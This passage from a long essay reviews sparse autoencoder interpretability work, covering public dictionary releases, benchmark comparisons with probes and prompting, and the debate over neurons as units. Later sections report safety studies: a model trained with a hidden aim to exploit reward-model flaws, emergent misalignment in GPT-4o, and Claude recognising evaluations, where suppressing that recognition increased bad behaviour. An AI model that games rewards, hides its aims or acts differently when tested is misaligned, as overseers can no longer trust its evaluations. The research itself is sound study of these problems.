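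The result depended on cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Latents with a similarity below 0.4 to everything in the smaller dictionary tended to reduce the error, so they supplied something the dictionary lacked. Latents closer to an existing one tended to increase the error. Without Gemma Scope, the study would still have had its main result, but less evidence that it applied beyond GPT-2 small.

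### What would have happened without it

The closest substitute was *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, October 2024), which released 256 autoencoders and transcoders for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. These covered four sites in each of 32 layers, in two dictionary sizes of about 32,000 and 128,000 latents. Most of the researchers were at Fudan University in Shanghai, and some of them were also at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory or the Shanghai Innovation Institute.

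Llama Scope was more open than Gemma Scope. Whereas the three companies had used private text, Zhengfu He and colleagues used a public collection of text and published their training code. They also simplified OpenAI's training method by starting with thousands of latents active on each token and reducing the number to k over the first tenth of the run. Dead latents were then rarely a problem, so they did not need the AuxK loss.

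This project would probably have gone ahead without Gemma Scope, in which case Gemma Scope made full coverage of a modern model available at most about three months earlier. The group cites Lieberum and colleagues for some of its choices, including the use of 16-bit numbers. But its members had already published work on tracing circuits with dictionaries, which needs several layers, and three months is a short time to plan and train 256 autoencoders in response to another group's release. Their success also suggests that some groups outside the largest AI companies could produce a suite of this kind, although few universities have such partners.

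Goodfire, an interpretability company, was also training autoencoders on Llama models. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, September 2024) presented a desktop interface for steering Llama 3 8B. In January 2025, Goodfire released autoencoder weights for Llama 3.1 8B and for Llama 3.3 70B, which is more than twice the size of the largest Gemma 2 (Balsam, McGrath and colleagues, 2025, *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*).

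People could also train their own autoencoders. Karvonen recommends dictionary_learning for experiments with new designs, because each design fits in a single file. The non-profit EleutherAI had a library better suited to large models, with specialised code for graphics processors and support for using several at once. *SAEBench* provided at least 200 more autoencoders in seven designs, along with eight measures for comparing them.

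Some questions about several layers can be studied with a single dictionary. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, a group at the University of Bristol trained one autoencoder on the residual stream of every layer together. They expected a latent to become active at some layer and stay active in later layers. Instead, a latent was often active at only one layer for a given token, and the layer could differ between tokens.

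*Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) argues that full suites of autoencoders are expensive and often learn the same latents repeatedly. It proposes a single autoencoder with a router that chooses which layer to read. *ScopeSAE* (2026) similarly criticizes Gemma Scope and Llama Scope for being collections of unconnected one-layer dictionaries.

Gemma Scope therefore seems mostly to have made research happen sooner, by months rather than years. The main exception is research on the autoencoders themselves. Llama Scope has two sizes at each site and one level of sparsity for each size, so Zaher's group could not have used it to separate the effects of size and sparsity. Somebody else might eventually have trained the hundreds of near-duplicate dictionaries needed, but that is an unattractive use of an academic group's budget.

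### Gemma Scope 2

On 19 December 2025 Google DeepMind released autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3, in all five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its 2024 release had covered only three layers of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The newer project stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as the 2024 project.

Gemma Scope 2 covers both the base and instruction-tuned versions of each model. For the instruction-tuned models, McDougall and colleagues trained the base dictionaries further on Gemma's own replies to prompts from public collections of conversations, which should help the dictionaries capture features specific to conversation. They also strengthened their penalty on frequent latents, which eliminated all latents active on more than 10% of tokens.

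The larger change was in transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input. The first release had supplied them only for Gemma 2 2B. If x is the MLP's input, y its output, and z the short list of active latents computed from x, then the new transcoders predict

ŷ = Dz + b + Sx

and training minimises ‖y − ŷ‖². The matrix S is a "skip connection". It handles whatever part of the MLP's work is a simple linear map, which leaves the latents free to represent the rest. Adding it reduced the error at a given L0.

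Computations are hard to trace through an MLP because it is nonlinear, so a change in its input has no fixed effect on its output. Transcoders make the tracing easier. If a researcher replaces the MLPs with transcoders and holds the attention patterns fixed, the direct contribution of latent i to a later latent j is zᵢ(eⱼ · dᵢ), apart from the rescaling that the model does between layers. Here zᵢ is the strength of latent i, dᵢ is the direction it writes along, and eⱼ is the direction that j reads along. If zᵢ is 2 and eⱼ · dᵢ is 0.3, the contribution is 0.6. The researcher can add up these contributions to see which earlier latents activated a later one.

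*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) applied this kind of tracing to AI agents that keep notes. The researchers looked for latents involved in writing to memory, reading from it and managing it, allowing up to ten for each operation. They selected the latents using 70% of the prompts. On the remaining 30%, they compared the effect of removing those latents with the effect of removing random ones from the same layers.

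| Operation | Gap in Gemma 3 1B | Gap in Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Managing | 0.27 | Not given |
| Writing | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| Reading | 0.05 | 0.33 |

The relevant activity was spread over layers 16 to 25 in the 1B model but concentrated at layer 31, near the end, in the 4B model. Researchers with dictionaries for only a few layers might easily have missed this. But the team had already found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen-3 models and used Gemma to check that it was not specific to Qwen.

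*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests whether machine-written descriptions of latents still hold when the text changes language, script or wording. It depended on a public release in a different way, because the researchers wanted to audit the standard dictionaries that people actually use. They analysed every layer of Gemma 3 27B, repeated the main analysis on the 1B and 12B models, and found the same general structure in Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope.

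*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) also used Gemma Scope 2, and *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) used it to study errors on multiple-choice questions. Google DeepMind had suggested open problems with both releases, including what fine-tuning does inside a model.

By this time Google DeepMind had more competition. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) relies on Qwen-3 transcoders, with 163,840 latents each, that Hanna and colleagues released in 2025. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* draws on Gemma Scope 2, Llama Scope, the Qwen-3 transcoders and another person's cross-layer transcoders, and also releases its own. Alibaba's Qwen team published *Qwen-Scope* (2026), with dictionaries for several Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Without Gemma Scope 2, researchers would still have had other models to work on, though perhaps not the same range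 of sizes within one family.

### How ready-made weights shape research

Free weights may also have narrowed what people study. Gemma Scope 2 has dictionaries of two sizes at every layer, but it offers more sizes and more levels of sparsity at only four layers of each model. In Gemma 3 4B these are layers 9, 17, 22 and 29. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), a study of how question format affects medical advice, examined only those four layers. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* used two of them and compared dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, the larger of which exist only at those four layers. But the agent-memory hub was at layer 31, which is not one of the four.

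The first release had a similar effect. Its series of dictionary sizes for Gemma 2 2B is at layer 12, where the study of canonical units ran its check. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* still used that layer as a test case in October 2026, more than two years after the release.

That study also shows how hard it can be to compete with a company's baseline. For comparison with Gemma Scope, it used SAE Lens to train BatchTopK and related autoencoders on about 50 million tokens. The smallest Gemma Scope dictionaries were trained on 80 times as many. A new design that loses to a baseline like that may be worse, or may just have had less training.

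One argument for everyone using the same few dictionaries is that results on one model are easier to compare. He et al. hoped that open suites would become a "common language" for researchers. The triage study used dissimilar dictionaries for its two models. Its Gemma dictionaries had a reconstruction error of about 14%, while its Qwen dictionary, which had four times as many latents, had an error of about 34%. A difference between the two models' results could therefore come from the autoencoders.

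None of these releases let outsiders study the models that Anthropic and OpenAI were selling. Testing a finding on several open models partly makes up for this, because a pattern that appears in Gemma, Llama and Qwen is more likely to appear in other models. But McDougall and colleagues justified covering Gemma 3 models of up to 27B parameters by arguing that some safety problems arise only in larger, modern models. By the same argument, other problems may arise only in models larger than any that outsiders have dictionaries for.

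## Whether the agreement of three labs showed that the method was useful

In 2024, the claim that sparse autoencoders "worked" on large models could mean that a lab had trained a large one, that people could understand its latents, or that the latents did some job better than a simpler tool. All three labs gave good evidence that large autoencoders could be trained. Their evidence on interpretability was more mixed. Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored random samples of latents and got encouraging results, while OpenAI reported that many random activations in GPT-4 did not fit a single meaning.

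The labs hardly tested whether latents beat simpler tools. Anthropic compared latents with simple probes on seven concepts where the latents had already worked. OpenAI compared single latents with single coordinates of the model, which is a weak baseline because a linear probe can use all the coordinates at once. Google DeepMind listed practical tasks, including detecting jailbreaks, among its open problems.

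### Why the agreement was weak evidence

All three labs assumed that models store concepts as directions, that only a few concepts are present at a time, and that single neurons are the wrong place to look for them. In its 2023 paper on a one-layer model, Anthropic wrote that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". In July 2024 its researchers wrote on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's interpretability site, that most of their work could adapt to features with several dimensions, but that it would be "back to the drawing board" if representations turned out not to be mathematically linear.

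Training an autoencoder successfully is a poor test of these assumptions, because an autoencoder rewrites any input as a sum of directions, whether or not the model uses those directions.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model really computes with the directions an autoencoder finds. If it does, a lab has a 90% chance of getting latents that look meaningful. If it doesn't, the lab still has a 60% chance, because text has patterns and people are good at finding themes in a list of examples. One success then raises the probability that the model uses those directions from 50% to 60%. Three successes raise it to 77% if each lab had a separate chance of being misled. But if anything that misled one lab would also mislead the others, the probability stays at 60%. The real case lies in between, since the labs used different models and training methods.

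Neuroscience has an example of a shared method producing a false result. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found signals that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. Other labs using that analysis could easily have made the same mistake. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues argue that interpretability has the same problem, because sparse autoencoders and several other methods can give plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random.

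Artificial data allows a stricter test, because researchers know the true directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four leading designs this way. In the conference version, three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Anthropic's autoencoders for Sonnet explained at least 65%, so a figure in this range is weak evidence that the latents are the right ones. The result applies to language models only to the extent that the artificial data resembles their activations. In 2022, Conjecture had found nearly perfect recovery with simpler artificial data.

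### Steering and detecting concepts

In January 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues published *AxBench*, the first large comparison of sparse autoencoders with other tools. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers across the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope's latents. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and they added 72 ordinary responses that didn't. The test set also had harder negative examples, which used a relevant word in an unrelated sense.

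For detection, each method scored passages for the presence of the concept. Detection was measured by AUROC, the chance that a passage with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The steering test measured how well each method made the model include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency.

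The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a low rating on any of them lowers it sharply. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give 0. Golden Gate Claude would probably have scored badly, because it often talked about the bridge instead of answering the question.

The table gives averages over the four layers. "Difference of averages" is the kind of probe that Anthropic had used in 2024.

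| Method | Uses labelled examples | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | No | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Yes | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | Yes | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | Yes | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent with the matching description | No | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with labels | Yes | 0.917 | 0.157 |
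| Trained linear probe | Yes | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | Yes | 0.914 | Not tested |

Prompting steered the models more than five times as well as the latents did. The difference of averages also beat the latents, though on individual concepts it did better only 59% of the time. Anthropic had found the opposite in most of its seven cases, but it used only one or two examples for each probe. The latents did steer better than the trained linear probe, so the simpler methods were not always better.

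In the detection test, each concept came from a latent's description, yet that latent detected the concept poorly. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose a latent instead, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionaries often contained a suitable latent, but it was not the one whose published description matched the concept. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor result to the descriptions, which tend to concern particular words and miss more abstract meanings. Counting words did about as well as the latents chosen with labelled examples, which suggests that the machine-written passages made detection fairly easy.

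Choosing a latent that detects a concept well did not improve steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* found that the latents that respond to a concept are often not the ones that promote it, which may explain this. Leaving out latents with little effect on the output improved steering two- to threefold. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, report that latents can come close to LoRA on AxBench when researchers use labels to select and describe them. This shows that AxBench underrated the dictionaries. But LoRA itself scored well below prompting, and the need for labelled examples removes one of the dictionaries' main advantages over a probe.

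### Probing under difficult conditions

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for situations in which latents should help. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page or whether one sentence implied another. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B, with dictionaries from Gemma Scope, and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, with dictionaries from Llama Scope.

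To make a probe from latents, they fitted a logistic regression to the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The competing methods were ordinary logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network, all applied to the model's raw activations. If the latents correspond to real concepts, a probe built on a few of them should be less likely to learn accidental patterns, especially with little data or bad labels.

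Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a researcher who tries every available method, keeps whichever does best on a validation set, and then uses it on new data. They asked whether that researcher would do better with latent probes among the options. This avoided comparing the best of many latent probes with a single baseline, which would have been unfair because one of many probes could win by luck.

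With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would choose a latent probe on 14 of the 113 tasks and do slightly worse overall. This can happen when a method looks best on the validation set but then does worse on new examples. Latent probes also gave no average improvement when there were only 2 to 1,024 training examples or when one class was rare. When the group corrupted up to half of the training labels, it could no longer trust the validation set, so it compared one latent probe directly with logistic regression and again found no advantage on average.

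Another test used eight datasets in which the new examples differed from the training examples, for instance by being in another language. Latent probes often transferred worse than logistic regression. The group then had OpenAI's o1 model rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were. On a task of detecting the phrase "living room" in a sentence, o1 ranked a latent for living rooms first and one for scientific equipment last. Using only the top-ranked latent raised the AUROC by 0.024 on this task and by 0.052 on another, while a third task seemed to require all eight. The descriptions were therefore somewhat useful, even though the resulting probes weren't competitive.

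The group also used the latents to find mislabelled data and accidental patterns in the datasets, but got similar results from ordinary probes by looking at the text that activated those probes most. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and Engels, who had wanted the autoencoders to do better, write that promising results kept disappearing when they found a strong baseline.

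### Whether the usual measures predict usefulness

Most work on training methods in 2024 tried to lower reconstruction error at a given L0. *SAEBench* tested whether this makes dictionaries more useful, comparing over 200 autoencoders on eight measures. These included the usual ones as well as probing with a few latents, removing selected knowledge from a model, and separating concepts that tend to occur together. Better scores on the usual measures did not reliably lead to better scores on the others.

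One of the eight measures concerns a fault called feature absorption. Suppose one latent is active on words beginning with S, and another on the word "short". The second latent's direction can include the "begins with S" direction, which lets the first latent stay inactive on "short". This uses one fewer active latent without increasing the error, so the usual training objective rewards it. But anyone who relies on the first latent to find words beginning with S will miss "short" and have no obvious way to tell.

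Matryoshka autoencoders, a later design, train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, so that the first few thousand latents must reconstruct the activation by themselves, which discourages absorption. In *SAEBench* they did slightly worse than other designs on reconstruction but substantially better at separating concepts, and that advantage grew with dictionary size. They would have looked worse than earlier designs on the measures that OpenAI and Google DeepMind mainly used to compare TopK and JumpReLU.

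OpenAI had warned that a lower error does not guarantee better latents, so it had proposed other measures. The 2025 results suggest that this warning applied to many of the comparisons between training methods, including the narrow lead Google DeepMind reported for JumpReLU.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025 Google DeepMind reported trying one of the practical tasks it had listed when it released Gemma Scope. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests to the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised by jailbreaks. Most of them had worked on Gemma Scope, so they had good reason to hope the attempt would succeed.

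They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training set. Both sets also included harmless requests about harmful text, such as to count its words. A probe that only detected dangerous words would get these wrong.

An ordinary linear probe on layer 20 was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts. The best single latent could not fit the training data. Probes using about 20 latents did fit it and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but they transferred less well than the linear probe to the unfamiliar jailbreaks, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the dictionaries further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

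Part of the problem was apparently that the autoencoder's reconstructions had lost information that helped with unfamiliar prompts. When the team trained linear probes on the reconstructions instead of the raw activations, the AUROC fell by only about 0.002 on familiar prompts, but by 0.048 on new ones, or 0.039 after the extra training.

Smith and colleagues could not tell why the latents did worse. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not help much. Or the dictionary might lack some necessary directions, which better training could fix. They also came to doubt their original argument that a perfect autoencoder should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data.

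The latents were most clearly useful for checking the data. One latent that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this difference and others before the final comparison. This also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the same accidental patterns, so the comparison somewhat understates the latents' contribution.

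The team decided to give basic research on autoencoders a lower priority, and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. Its reasons included the results on steering and probing, an unsuccessful attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and the scarcity of clear successes. One of the few successes it accepted was a study in which latents worked better than other methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns, though the team considered this task rather artificial.

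The negative results are not fully independent either. Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote both the probing paper and Google DeepMind's report, and Wu and colleagues thank Nanda for advice on choosing latents. All three studies relied mainly on Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries, so if those were unusually poor, all three results would understate the method's usefulness. The Llama replication makes this less likely, but nobody outside Anthropic could run the same tests on Sonnet's dictionary of 34 million latents.

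### Where the latents helped

Steering and probing tests start from a concept already chosen, which favours methods that learn from labels. Templeton and colleagues argued that a dictionary's main advantage was that it could reveal concepts nobody had thought to look for. The best evidence for this advantage comes from investigations.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a secret aim. They first taught it about supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws, for example by putting chocolate in recipes where it did not belong. The model also exploited other flaws that it had not been trained to exploit.

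Four teams who knew none of this investigated the model. The three that could examine its internals and training data all found its aim, using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth could only send it prompts, and failed. This was a realistic test of the method, but it does not show how much the latents contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data, which described the flaws.

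OpenAI used autoencoders to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts behaving badly in general. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues compared the latents of GPT-4o before and after such training. They found one latent that was active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Raising its activation made the original model misbehave, and lowering it in the misaligned models reduced the misbehaviour. OpenAI had shown no comparable control over GPT-4 in 2024.

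At about the same time, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues also reduced misalignment with a simpler method. They found a direction by taking the difference between a Qwen model's average activations in misaligned and ordinary answers. Removing that direction greatly reduced misalignment, even in models that had become misaligned through training on other data. The two groups used different models, so their results don't show which method controls behaviour better. The latent did come with examples that suggested what it meant, which the difference of averages doesn't provide.

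Anthropic later used circuit tracing to study how one concept leads to another, a question its Kobe Bryant example had left open. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) applied cross-layer transcoders to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then for Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to Sacramento. The team said its method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

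Later work at Anthropic found several features for the word "green" that were activated by similar text and promoted similar words. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, such features can still have different effects on the model's behaviour, so looking at examples is not enough to tell what part a feature plays in a circuit. Arora and colleagues have also built a method of circuit tracing that uses the model's own neurons, which avoids the compute needed to train a dictionary.

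In November 2025 Anthropic described a smaller but clearly measured case. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy dropped to 48.1% when the prompt suggested that the user meant to do harm. The researchers traced the drop to a refusal feature that stopped parts of the model attending to the correct answer. Lowering this one feature raised accuracy to 93%. Other researchers had already found refusal directions in open models by subtracting average activations, so finding the direction may not require an autoencoder, but the dictionary helped to explain how the feature interfered with the answer.

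Anthropic also uses latents when it assesses new models before release. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it looked for internal representations that showed the model recognised tests. Suppressing some of them made bad behaviour somewhat more common, which meant that ordinary test results had been a little too favourable. In its June 2026 notes, Anthropic calls autoencoders a valuable tool for characterising safety-related behaviour. Its researchers find a worrying transcript, see which latents are active in it, and can then use those latents to monitor other transcripts.

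According to the same notes, the latents are difficult to use in practice because a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of activations, many of which concern grammar or particular words. For Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used contrasting prompts to narrow the latents down. The notes also describe an experiment on a Qwen model with an autoencoder trained on the average activation over a whole turn of conversation. When the assistant got a number puzzle wrong, the ordinary autoencoder's latents mostly concerned arithmetic and digits, while the new autoencoder's strongest latent concerned incorrect answers to puzzles. A judge model preferred the new latents as a description of the turn 77% of the time. However, they were worse for identifying one turn among ten, with 74% accuracy against 95% for the ordinary latents.

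These uses are good evidence that latents help people form hypotheses about a model. They are weaker evidence that the same people would have failed without latents, because few of the investigations had a second team try the same task with only simpler tools. Anthropic's continued use of the method is some evidence that it is useful, since its researchers could have used probes instead.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind no longer prioritise a complete account of a model. Google DeepMind described its move towards solving safety problems directly in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. A year later, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, from breaking models down into interpretable components to monitoring them and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

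### The challenge from neurons

In October 2026 *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, questioned the reason for training dictionaries. Cammarata had helped produce some of the early evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts, including the image-model neuron that responded to both cats and cars, but now argues that the field misread that evidence. In the same image model, changes to the architecture made 99–100% of last-layer neurons easy to interpret, without enlarging the model or changing its training data.

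In modern language models, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata treats the two sides, or poles, separately. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B suggested that roughly 90% of poles have one main function and another 7% have two related functions. Many apparently unrelated responses turned out to extend an earlier one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

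Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says Chris Potts of Stanford, a co-author of *AxBench*, considered the essay little more than a hunch. It also reports that Jacob Hilton, at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how a leading model works.

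Goodfire followed with measurements on one model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert layers to zero raised its loss by only 2.9%. A judge model given written descriptions of neurons could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, though this was an easy test because the comparison was with random text. The descriptions worked best for strong activations, and Tigges, Kowal and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

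In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, studied what a neuron adds to the residual stream. They read this with the J-lens, which Anthropic had developed to show the concepts a model represents at intermediate layers. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B helped produce the name "John" both for a password-cracking program and for the author of a Gospel. This neuron has two unrelated meanings if judged by the text that activates it, but it makes the same contribution in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

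These findings conflict less with Anthropic's 2024 comparison than their titles suggest. Templeton and colleagues found that descriptions predicted the activations of randomly chosen latents in Claude 3 Sonnet better than those of randomly chosen neurons. The 2026 studies used other models and better tools for writing descriptions, and they put more weight on strong activations or on outputs. Neurons could be quite interpretable by these standards and still have scored below latents in the 2024 test. The studies also don't contradict the finding that most of Sonnet's latents did not match any single neuron, since a concept can depend on many neurons that are each easy to describe.

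People inferred from such comparisons that neurons are too tangled to study and that a dictionary is therefore necessary, and the conflict is with this inference. It most directly affects the 2023 work on MLP neurons and Gemma Scope's MLP dictionaries. Anthropic's and OpenAI's large dictionaries read the residual stream, which has no neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. If that is right, dictionaries for the residual stream could still be necessary.

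Even if every neuron has a clear meaning, a large model can also need too many of them on each token for a person to read. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The largest model has 62 layers, so it needs an average of about 4,600 neurons per layer. Anthropic's dictionaries for Sonnet used fewer than 300 latents per token for one layer, though their effect on loss is unknown.

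Neurons are attractive for practical work because they need no dictionary. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. The neurons were usually worse than classifiers trained on labels at detecting harmful text, but they helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models. Autoencoders had looked strongest at auditing, so comparing them directly with neurons on that task would be more informative than another comparison of how interpretable each unit looks.

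### What the later tests mean for credit

In the earlier calculation, Anthropic received 141.5 days of credit for its part in bringing forward the first large demonstration. The value of that credit is the number of days multiplied by the benefit of having the result for a day, compared with what people could have done without it. For detecting harmful requests in Gemma 2, that benefit was close to zero, because a linear probe worked better and took less compute. For finding the cause of a puzzling behaviour, the benefit may be considerable, but nobody has measured it well.

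The value could be negative if an early success drew people away from better work. Smith and colleagues thought something like this might have happened. The 2024 papers are only partly responsible, because Anthropic and OpenAI both described serious doubts about the method.

Like a positive result, a negative result is valuable because it can change what people do next. If half of the field's roughly 50 full-time researchers in 2024 were working on autoencoders, and a good negative result six months earlier would have led half of that group to move to something better, it would have saved about six person-years of work. The real number could be much higher or lower.

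The labs that released weights deserve part of the credit for these tests. If a test needed somebody to run it and either Gemma Scope or Llama Scope to run it on, the Shapley value would give two-thirds of the credit to the testers and one-sixth to each release. On this accounting, Google DeepMind's most useful contribution in 2024 may have been releasing weights that let other people find out where its dictionaries failed.
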